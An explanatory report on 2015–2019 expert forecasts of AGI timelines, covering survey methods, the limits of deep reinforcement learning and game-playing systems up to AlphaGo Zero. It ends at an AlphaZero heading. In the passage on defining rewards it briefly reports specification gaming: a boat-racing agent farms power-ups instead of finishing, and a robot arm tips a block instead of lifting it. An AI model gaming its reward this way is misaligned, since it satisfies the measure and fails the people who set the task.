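# The case for long AGI timelines from the limits of deep learning, 2015–2019

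## What was being forecast, and what forecasters said from 2015 to 2019

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work. Between 2015 and 2019, most AI researchers who forecast when it would arrive expected it to take decades. They made these forecasts during a boom in deep learning, which had brought rapid advances in image recognition, speech recognition, translation and game playing. Researchers were also publishing growing evidence of its limits. Deep learning systems needed vast amounts of experience, failed when someone altered their input slightly, had little common sense and controlled robots poorly. Many people saw these limits as a reason to expect AGI late.

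### Deep learning after 2012

A neural network is a mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training improves the weights through repeated small changes. At each step, a program measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

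In supervised learning, people label the training examples beforehand with the desired output, such as the name of the object in each photograph. Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward instead of labels. A program acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a reward, such as the score. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Pretraining means training a network on a large, general body of data, for example by predicting missing words in web text, before engineers adapt it or apply it to a particular task.

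The deep learning boom began with the 2012 ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the best rival program. Neural networks were decades old by then, but the Toronto group had a very large labelled dataset and graphics chips fast enough to train on it, which earlier researchers had lacked. Within a few years, most of computer vision and speech recognition had adopted the same approach.

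### What a forecast consists of

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A long timeline has a median of 2050 or later. The near-term probability is the chance a forecaster in 2015–2019 gave to AGI arriving within the next ten to twenty years.

Two forecasts with the same median can give different near-term probabilities. Suppose two people forecasting in 2018 both have a median of 2060, 42 years away. The first thinks that one idea is missing and that someone is equally likely to find it in any year. The chance of AGI within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/42), or about 1.6% a year. The second thinks that four breakthroughs are missing, that they must come in sequence, and that each takes about eleven years on average. With *x* = 0.0874*t*, the chance of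 having all four within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*x*)(1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6).

| | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing idea | 15% | 28% | 50% |
| Four breakthroughs in a row | 1.2% | 10% | 50% |

They would give the same answer to a journalist who asked when AGI was coming, but the probabilities they assign to its arrival in the next decade differ by a factor of more than ten. The first column matters more than the last for anyone deciding in 2018 how urgently to prepare.

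Forecasts also depend on the event the forecaster has in mind. The researchers who ran the main 2016 survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is mostly a harder standard to meet than AGI, since it covers every task rather than almost all and adds a condition about cost. It is looser in one respect, because a collection of specialised machines would satisfy it. HLMI dates are therefore a rough and somewhat late proxy for AGI dates. Most other surveys of the period used an easier standard, and several also called it HLMI.

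### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known survey of these years. In May and June 2016 the team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Using public information, the team compared respondents with a sample of 399 people who had not replied, and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. People with unusual views about AGI could still have been more likely to reply.

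Each respondent supplied three points on a curve, for example the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's three points and averaged the distributions. The averaged distribution gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025. When asked about progress in machine learning, 67% of respondents said it had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and 10% said the reverse, though the median career was only six years long.

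Individual respondents disagreed widely. Those who took their first degree in Asia put the 50% mark 30 years away, while those who took theirs in North America put it 74 years away. Neither citation counts nor seniority predicted the dates respondents gave.

A randomly chosen subset of respondents answered a differently worded question about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so this point should come no later than HLMI. But respondents put it far later, giving it a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years and a 10% chance within 20.

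AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, published the raw answers in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and they make the gap look even stranger. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the median respondent said 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, a thousandfold difference. When asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance, the median respondent said 50 for automating the job of AI researcher and 40 for HLMI, which includes that job.

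One likely cause is the order of the questions. Respondents were asked about all labour only after estimating automation dates for several particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and then for an existing occupation they expected to be among the last automated. This order brings hard cases to mind and invites a later answer each time. Whatever the cause, few respondents can have taken their dates from a detailed model of AI progress. The gap was still there in the survey's 2023 edition. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives that edition's medians as 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for full automation, using the original method of averaging.

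### How the method moves the near-term probability

A subtler effect of wording appears in all these surveys. Some respondents give years for fixed probabilities, while others give probabilities for fixed years. Both sets of answers should describe the same probability curve, but they differ. In the raw 2016 data that AI Impacts published, respondents asked for a year put the 50% point for HLMI 40 years away, while those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts, and Grace and colleagues averaged over both.

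The choice of average matters as much, though mainly for the early years. The 2016 team took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. In the early years most people's figures are close to zero and a minority's are high, so the minority pulls the mean well above what a typical respondent believes. In Adamczewski's example, one person says 10% and another says 1%, which gives a mean of 5.5%. If the second person becomes ten times more sceptical and says 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. In the 2023 data, he finds that taking the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean makes early arrival look less likely for every question he plots.

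Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the 2016 figures in *Forecasting AI Progress* by taking the median of the parameters that describe each person's curve. The 50% date hardly changed, moving from 2061 to 2058, but the 10% date moved from 2025 to 2032, and the chance of HLMI by 2025 fell from 10% to 2%. The raw answers are closer to the lower figure. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI within ten years gave a median of 1%, while those asked to name a year put the 10% point 15 years away. The same survey can therefore support a near-term probability of 10% or 1%, and its 10% date depends on a statistical convention. The medians near 2060 are more robust, at least under the HLMI wording.

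### Walsh's poll and the views of non-experts

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, worried instead about who answered expert polls. The standard reference before 2016 was a 2012–2013 poll by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, with median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Walsh's *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* points out that 72 of the poll's 170 respondents had attended a conference devoted to building general intelligence, and so might be expected to think it close. In January and February 2017 he put the same question to 200 authors from general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. He does not report how many people he invited, so the response rate can't be calculated.

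The AI experts gave median dates of 2035, 2061 and 2109 for the three probabilities, and the roboticists gave 2033, 2065 and 2118. Grace and colleagues took the closeness of these medians to their own as a sign that their result was not specific to machine learning. The agreement is odd, however, because Walsh had kept the older definition, a computer able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That definition is much easier to meet, so his respondents should have named earlier dates.

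Walsh also polled 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Their median dates were 2026, 2039 and 2060, all earlier than the experts' dates, with the 90% date about half a century earlier. Americans in general had even shorter timelines. In *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2018 opinion survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the median of 2,000 respondents gave a 54% chance that machines would outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a 50% chance, so general technical training made little difference, but people who had published AI research gave much later dates.

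People closer to the subject were not always more cautious, although Walsh's view was roughly that researchers knew the obstacles and the public did not. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey from the summer of 2018 of people at three conferences, which received 164 complete answers from 406 addresses collected, a rate of 40%. Those who attended the conference on human-level AI expected every scenario sooner than the other respondents did and were more certain about it. They may know the most about general intelligence, but they may equally have chosen the field because they already thought the goal was near.

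The same survey is the best evidence on how much the definition matters, because each respondent saw several definitions together. For AI systems that could collectively do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, the median answers were ten years for a 10% chance and 25 years for an even chance. Raising the share of tasks to 99% moved the two figures to 25 and 50 years. The answers were 15 and 32.5 years when a single broadly capable system had to do 90% of the tasks, which is the closest any survey of the period came to AGI as defined above. Counted from 2018, that is a 10% chance by 2033 and an even chance by about 2051, which barely counts as a long timeline. People evidently distinguish between these events when they see the definitions together, but when they see only one, they seem to fall back on a general sense that the event is about forty years away.

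### The 2019 survey and the returning respondents

Zhang and colleagues repeated the survey in September and October 2019, and sent a corrected form to part of the sample in March 2020. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and received 524 replies (20%), of which 296 were usable for the forecasts. Their main question asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, a lower bar than in the 2016 survey. The 10% date was 2034 and the 50% date 2060, almost unchanged from the re-analysed 2016 figures of 2032 and 2058. The combined curve gave a 5% chance by 2030 and an 18% chance by 2040. The wording effect also recurred, as respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave waiting times a little over half as long as those who gave probabilities for fixed years. However, the team cautions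 that its regression results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of variables tested.

They also resurveyed the 352 people from 2016, using the original HLMI definition. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match old and new answers for 49 of them. This was apparently the first time anyone had gone back to the same AI forecasters. Their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076 and their 10% date from 2037 to 2042, and the chance they gave to HLMI by 2040 had dropped from about 15% to 8%. Forecasters whose expectations are met keep the same calendar date as time passes, but this group's 50% date had moved fourteen years later in little more than three years, as though progress since 2016 had been slower than they expected.

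That reading needs caution, because the change was not statistically significant and the two halves of the group moved in opposite directions. Among the 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years fell from 10% to 4%. Among the 27 who named years, the median wait for an even chance of HLMI shortened from 47 years to 40. People with first degrees from Asia, who gave the earliest dates, also made up a smaller share of those who answered a second time than of those who did not (14% against 29%). The safest description is that three years of fast progress had not brought the experts' dates forward.

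Respondents did expect particular achievements sooner than before. Of the 18 that appeared in both surveys, respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates for 13 than respondents had in 2016. The 50% date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034, and the one for matching the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the change for novels may reflect new language models such as BERT, released in 2018. But they found no significant correlation between a person's dates for such tasks and the same person's date for human-level machine intelligence.

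| Survey | Event | Respondents (response rate) | 10% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | HLMI | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 |
| The same data, re-analysed by Zhang and colleagues | HLMI | as above | 2032 | 2058 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Full automation of labour | subset of the 352 | 2036 | 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017, AI experts | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 200 (not reported) | 2035 | 2061 |
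| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | One system doing 90% of paid tasks | 164 (40%) | 2033 | about 2051 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 296 (20% before exclusions) | 2034 | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, returning respondents | HLMI | 49 (24% before exclusions) | 2042 | 2076 |

### From limits to dates

The surveys recorded many dates but few reasons. In the 2016 data, the closest thing to reasons is a set of answers about what people outside the field misunderstood. According to AI Impacts, of the 74 respondents who described a misunderstanding, 18% said that outsiders underestimated how far off AGI was at the current rate, 14% that they overestimated the state of the art, and 12% that they underestimated the distance to general, open-ended abilities. Walsh was more specific in his own comments, naming manipulation, common-sense reasoning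 and natural language understanding as fundamental areas in which robotics and AI still had difficulty. Researchers who argued for late dates in essays and books listed similar problems.

The typical machine learning researcher of 2019 gave AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2060 and only about a one-in-twenty chance by 2030. A limit of deep learning supported the late median if there was reason to think that removing it would take decades. It supported the low near-term probability only if it was unlikely to be overcome within ten or twenty years by any route, including building larger networks and training them on more data. Did the limits that researchers had documented by 2019 support both numbers?

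## Deep reinforcement learning: slow, unstable and tied to one task

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), the trial-and-error branch of deep learning, produced some of the most publicised AI successes of the period, but people who worked with it found it slow, unreliable and narrow. The best-known catalogue of its failures is *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), a February 2018 essay by Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google Brain. Most of his examples come from other people's papers.

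### How a deep Q-network learns a game

The field's standard test was a collection of Atari 2600 video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which many later agents built on. An agent here is the program that chooses the actions.

DQN's input is the last four screens, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It uses more than one because a single screen would show where a ball is but not which way it is moving. The network turns these pixels into one number for each available action, and games have between 4 and 18 actions. Each number estimates the action's value, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less than earlier ones. At first the agent always acts at random. After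 the first million frames, it acts at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the random actions, it would rarely find anything better than what it already does.

Nobody supplies the true values, so the training program has to construct its own targets. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. The target for the estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) is

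*r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) over all next actions *a′*),

where *γ* is a discount slightly below 1. For example, say the estimate for moving left was 2.0, the move earned 1 point, and the best estimate on the next screen is 1.5. With *γ* = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, and training shifts the weights so that the estimate rises a little from 2.0 towards 2.485. The program also stores the last million frames of play and trains on random samples from them. Each moment of play then contributes to many updates, and no update depends on a run of nearly identical screens.

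Mnih and colleagues used the same network and settings for seven games, with no game-specific programming. After 10 million frames on each game, about 46 hours of play at 60 frames a second, the agent beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

The procedure also explains why learning takes so long. The network starts with random weights, so it has no knowledge of balls, walls or enemies. Its only guidance is the score, and the points for a good move may arrive thousands of steps later. Each update moves information about a reward back only one step, so the estimates for early moves stay poor until the estimates for later moves have improved.

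### Eighty-three hours

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six published improvements to DQN in one agent and tested it on 57 games. They rescaled each game's score so that random play gives 0% and a human expert's average gives 100%, and then took the median over the games. Irpan read from their graph that Rainbow passed 100% at about 18 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is

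18,000,000 ÷ 60 = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours

of play for each game, starting from nothing every time. Most people, he noted, pick up an Atari game within a few minutes.

The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because picking up a game is easier than matching an expert. A better comparison uses the practice time of the professional tester who set the human scores. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) gives this as about two hours, which means Rainbow needed roughly 40 times as much play as the tester. The tester had also spent a lifetime watching objects move and collide, so the ratio reflects prior experience as well as faster learning.

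Rainbow was nevertheless a big improvement. According to Irpan, the previous record for reaching the median human level was 70 million frames, and DQN never reached that level even after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play. Rainbow matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames.

The inefficiency mattered little on Atari, because a simulator can run much faster than a real console. Rainbow processed those 7 million frames, or 32 hours of play, in under ten hours on one graphics chip. Many groups raised their scores by training on more frames. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) found that the most ambitious projects increased their frames per game 450-fold after 2015, from 200 million to 90 billion, or nearly 48 years of continuous play. He attributes about half of the progress in top Atari scores to the extra frames.

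### Identical runs, different results

Irpan also trained an agent to balance a simulated pendulum. The task has three input numbers and one output, and the reward rises steadily as the pendulum nears the vertical. He ran his finished program ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Seven runs worked and three failed.

Ten runs are too few to measure a failure rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But a supervised learning program that failed so often would almost certainly contain a bug. In deep RL, a researcher could not tell a bug from bad luck. Irpan had allowed two or three weeks to reproduce one published algorithm, but it took him six weeks, even with its first author available to answer questions.

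Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested algorithms that control simulated robots. They trained a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 0.0016, even though the groups differed only by chance. Ten runs can be split into two fives in 126 ways, so one striking split does not show how often a typical comparison misleads. But *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep RL paper Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, so some of the field's reported improvements may have been luck.

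Results also depended on the code. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, with the same settings. On HalfCheetah the implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205. On Hopper, a less stable simulated robot, they scored 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828, so the worst implementation on HalfCheetah was the best on Hopper. Another algorithm failed to learn at all when the researchers multiplied every reward by some constants, even though this does not change which behaviour is best.

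Later researchers tackled this problem with large-scale experiments. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments on the effects of design choices in five simulated control tasks. Results depended surprisingly heavily on the agent's initial distribution of actions. Findings like this suggest that much of the instability was an engineering problem, which researchers could reduce by testing many settings. In 2018 it mainly slowed research down, because each training run already needed a large amount of experience and researchers had to repeat it with several random seeds for every setting worth trying.

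### New opponents and new levels

An agent that had learned a task well often failed when the task changed slightly. Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on a grid. They repeated the training, changing only the random seed, and then made agents from separate runs play each other. On the smallest map, these new pairs earned 34% less total reward than pairs that had trained together. On two other maps, they earned 63% and 72% less. Irpan used this as an example of overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of the training conditions instead of the general task.

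He warned readers that he usually cited papers for their negative examples and left out the positive ones. Here he left out two important results from Lanctot's team. The team found almost no loss in two other games, where the agents collected apples or walked to a destination and hardly needed to react to each other. It also cut the laser-tag losses to 6%, 8% and 15% with a new method that trained each agent against a mixture of other agents' strategies.

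In 2018, several groups tested agents on new levels of the game they had been trained on. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) trained agents on one level of a simple version of Zelda. The agents scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than random play on others.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 10 to 10,000 small mazes containing objects that added or subtracted points. The best agents reached the maximum score on every training set, but those trained on only ten mazes did badly on new ones. The team then randomised which objects added or subtracted points in each training maze, which left nothing general to learn. Agents with small training sets still scored almost perfectly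 on them, so they must have memorised the mazes. Adding randomness to the game, a common safeguard, did not reliably prevent or expose memorisation.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most informative test in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They built CoinRun, a platform game that can generate unlimited levels, in which a character must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far end. They trained a small network and a deeper one on different numbers of levels and measured the percentage of levels each could solve.

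| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |

People used results like the first row to support the pessimistic case, since a hundred levels would be ample for a person and these agents still failed a third of the new ones. The same table also contained evidence against that case. The gap almost disappeared as the variety of levels grew, and it disappeared much sooner with the deeper network. A maze game showed the same pattern but needed more levels, with agents solving 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000 and 99% after training on 128,000.

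The reply had limits too, because all the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones and so didn't test whether agents could handle a different game. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, also found good generalisation in simulation once the training data were diverse enough, but more overfitting when agents worked from natural images. Learning from a small number of levels stayed hard for years. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) describes experiments in which agents trained for reward on 200 levels overfitted in two of three games once the researchers gave them a memory.

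### Why this seemed to matter for AGI

Most valuable work involves taking actions whose results arrive later, and deep RL was the main candidate for learning to do such work. In principle, it applies to any task with a measurable reward. Irpan described it as one of the closest things the field had to AGI, and he thought this explained the hype around it.

Most valuable work has no fast simulator. Dorner cites a price of $25 for a billion frames from one game simulator, at which 18 million frames would cost 45 cents. But a physical machine would need the full 83 hours to get that much practice, and it might break. An agent learning to run a company might wait months for a single informative reward. When Irpan looked for deep RL systems in commercial use, the best he could find were two Google projects, one for saving power in data centres and one for designing image-recognition networks.

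Someone also has to define the reward, and an agent may earn it in ways nobody wanted. In one of Irpan's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game got more points by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race, so it never finished. In another, a robot arm was rewarded according to the height of a block's bottom face, and it learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. For open-ended jobs such as managing people or writing a good report, nobody knew how to write down a suitable reward.

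Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, argued more generally in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018) that the problem with deep RL was learning from scratch. He compared it to learning a board game without being told its aim or its scoring, purely by losing thousands of times. He considered this about the least efficient way to learn, and said it tended to produce narrow and brittle skills. Since the agents that had mastered Go also learned this way, he argued that forecasts of imminent AGI based on Go could safely be dismissed.

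Kurenkov's diagnosis gives only limited support to long timelines. If the problems come from agents starting with no knowledge, giving them knowledge from another source should reduce those problems, as Kurenkov proposed. The evidence counted strongly against AGI by 2030 only under two assumptions that were open to question in 2018: that agents would have to learn to act mostly from scratch, and that the amount of experience they needed would fall slowly.

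### The routes out that Irpan listed

Irpan thought deep RL could work in time. He summed up his attitude as a lot of short-term pessimism with even more long-term optimism, and he ended his essay with a list of plausible ways forward:

- Faster hardware would make wasted experience matter less, though he doubted that hardware would fix everything.
- Agents could learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practise inside it. He thought this would save a great deal of experience, but that learning good models from images was usually too hard.
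- Extra training signals, such as predicting parts of the input, could supplement a reward that seldom arrives.
- Developers could train a model by a faster method first and use RL only for fine-tuning, as DeepMind had done with the first version of AlphaGo.
- Agents could learn the reward itself from human demonstrations or ratings.
- Knowledge from earlier tasks could speed up new ones, or give the agent useful starting assumptions about the real world.
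- Harder and more varied training environments could make learning easier, because an agent cannot overfit to any single one.

He gave no probabilities, and the list is long enough that some of it was likely to come true. Still, in early 2018 a leading critic of deep RL could name several ways around its limits, each supported by published work.

### How the Atari gap closed

Within four years the Atari gap had closed on a standard, slightly easier test. The Atari 100K benchmark limits an agent to 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play, on each of 26 games. In 2019 SimPLe, an early world-model agent, reached a median of 14% of the human score. EfficientZero, the agent described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), reached a median of 109% and a mean of 194%. DQN had needed 500 times as much data for a similar result.

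EfficientZero combines two of the routes on Irpan's list. It learns a world model and uses it to search through possible sequences of actions before each move. It is also trained to predict a compressed description of the next screen, and the prediction is compared with the description of the screen that actually appears. This extra training signal provides hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, compared with one from the reward.

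Schwarzer and colleagues passed the human level in 2023 without a world model. Their agent, BBF, uses a network several times wider and deeper than DQN's and trains on each piece of experience far more often, making eight updates per step of play compared with DQN's one every four steps. This much repetition would normally cause severe overfitting, so the program periodically resets part of the network towards random weights. Training takes about six hours on a single graphics chip. A larger network alone was not enough, since an earlier agent stopped improving when the team widened its network. BBF's typical score is above the human level, but it still scores below that level on some of the 26 games.

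DreamerV3, which a team led by Danijar Hafner released in 2023, showed that world models could work well outside Atari games. It learned many kinds of task with the same settings, and it was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long sequence of steps, without human examples. Schwarzer and colleagues note that its performance improved steadily as the world model grew. DreamerV3 still needed weeks of game time to find diamonds.

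A forecaster could have predicted some of this progress. Dorner estimated that the experience needed to reach a given Atari score had halved every 10 to 18 months. Getting from Rainbow's 18 million frames to 400,000 takes about five and a half halvings, or roughly five to eight years, which gives a date between 2022 and 2025. EfficientZero arrived slightly earlier, though on 26 games and not the full 57. Dorner published his estimate in 2021, but the record on the full benchmark dated from 2018, so someone could have made a similar extrapolation at the end of that year. He also found that two of the most data-efficient results of 2019 were essentially Rainbow with different settings, so part of the inefficiency that Irpan described existed because hardly anyone had tried to remove it.

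### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

RL mattered most for AGI as a way to fine-tune models that had already learned a great deal by other means. By 2022 OpenAI was doing this with language models. It first trained a model to predict text, then used human ratings of the model's answers as the reward. In September 2024 the company released o1, which it had trained with large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a similar model, R1.

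One of DeepSeek's experiments used a particularly simple form of reinforcement learning (RL). The team gave a pretrained language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and training made those that scored above the batch's average more likely and the others less likely. The model saw no worked solutions at this stage. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. By 2026 the leading laboratories all trained their models with some form of RL after pretraining.

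Starting from a pretrained model removes the worst of the problem Kurenkov described. A network with random weights, choosing among 100,000 word fragments, would produce a particular three-fragment answer about once in 10^15 attempts and so would almost never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that is already right one time in six gets useful feedback on many problems straight away. It also has knowledge of many subjects, so one model can work on mathematics, code and ordinary questions, whereas DQN needed a new network for each game.

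This success avoided many of the problems Irpan had documented without solving them. The new method still uses a lot of trial and error, but the trials consist of text, which computers can generate easily and often check automatically. The pretraining data run to trillions of words, far more than any person reads in a lifetime. Researchers did solve the narrower problem of learning Atari games in two hours for most games in the benchmark, and careful engineering made training much more dependable. They did not find a general way for an agent with no prior knowledge to learn an unfamiliar task from as little experience as a person needs.

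Getting around deep RL's problems matters as much to an AGI forecast as solving them, if the resulting system can do the work. The evidence of 2018 justified a low probability that agents learning everything from reward would reach AGI within ten years. It was much less informative about RL applied to a model that already had broad knowledge, because GPT and BERT, the pretrained language models that made this combination look promising, came out only later that year.

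## Game-playing systems from AlphaGo to AlphaStar

The methods that Irpan criticised also produced programs that beat some of the world's best players. Between October 2015 and November 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built systems that reached a professional level or better at Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and two complex video games. People on both sides of the debate over AGI timelines cited these systems, some for their abilities and others for how much help and training they needed.

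### AlphaGo and the forecasts about Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and programmers had never found good rules for judging who was ahead. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that it might take another ten years for a program to beat a top professional on equal terms. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

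AlphaGo learned partly from human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). One of its networks learned to predict the moves of expert players and then improved through reinforcement learning. Another learned to predict the winner from a position, and a search program used both networks to look ahead.

Coulom's guess was about eight years too long, and he was not unusual. DeepMind's paper on the Fan Hui match described such a win as something people had thought was at least a decade away. Experts could therefore badly overestimate how long a specific task would take. But the AGI forecasts of the period did not all overlook AlphaGo. Grace and colleagues ran their survey two to three months after Lee Sedol's defeat, and their respondents, who had seen the match, still gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061.

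The same survey also asked about AI beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. The question gave rough figures of 50,000 games for Lee Sedol's lifetime and 100 million for AlphaGo. Respondents thought AI would not have an even chance of doing this for more than 15 years. They evidently saw reducing the amount of practice AlphaGo needed as a separate and much harder problem.

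### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It starts with a network with random weights. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for every possible move, as a rough proposal of what to play. It also produces a number, *v*, that estimates the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

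Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search improves on the network's proposal. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which starts from the current position and plays imaginary moves for both sides until it reaches a position it has not examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move on the way there. At each step, a simulation picks the move with the highest value of

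*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N*<sub>total</sub> / (1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average evaluation of the move so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, and *N* is the number of times simulations have tried it. *N*<sub>total</sub> is the total for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. The term after the plus sign is large for moves to which the network gave a high probability, but it shrinks as the search tries them. The search therefore begins with the moves the network rated most probable and shifts towards those with the best average evaluations.

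For example, suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 79 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B 19 times, with an average value of 0.30. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.175 and B scores 0.30 + 0.1 × 10/20 = 0.35, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, it might end up with 70% of the simulations.

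The program then picks a move according to how often the search tried each one, and plays both sides in this way until the game ends. Every position in the game now provides two training targets: the share of tries that each move received, *π*, and the final result, *z*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where *p* is the network's probability for a move and the sum runs over all moves. (There is also a small penalty for large weights.) The squared term grows when the network misjudges who will win, and the sum grows when its proposals differ from the search's conclusions. In the example, training would raise the probability of B from 10% towards 70%. The next search starts from better proposals, so it finds better moves still, and these become the next targets.

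This loop avoids much of what made DQN slow to learn. Both sides use the same network, so each wins roughly half the time at any skill level, and the program always has a useful result to learn from. The search also supplies a target for every possible move at every turn, whereas DQN had only a single score that might arrive thousands of steps late.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. That training run later became a prominent point on charts of growing compute. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program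 played better than it did within 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero still had a perfect simulator of Go, because its search used the exact rules to work out the position after each imaginary move. The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

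### AlphaZero plays chess and shogi

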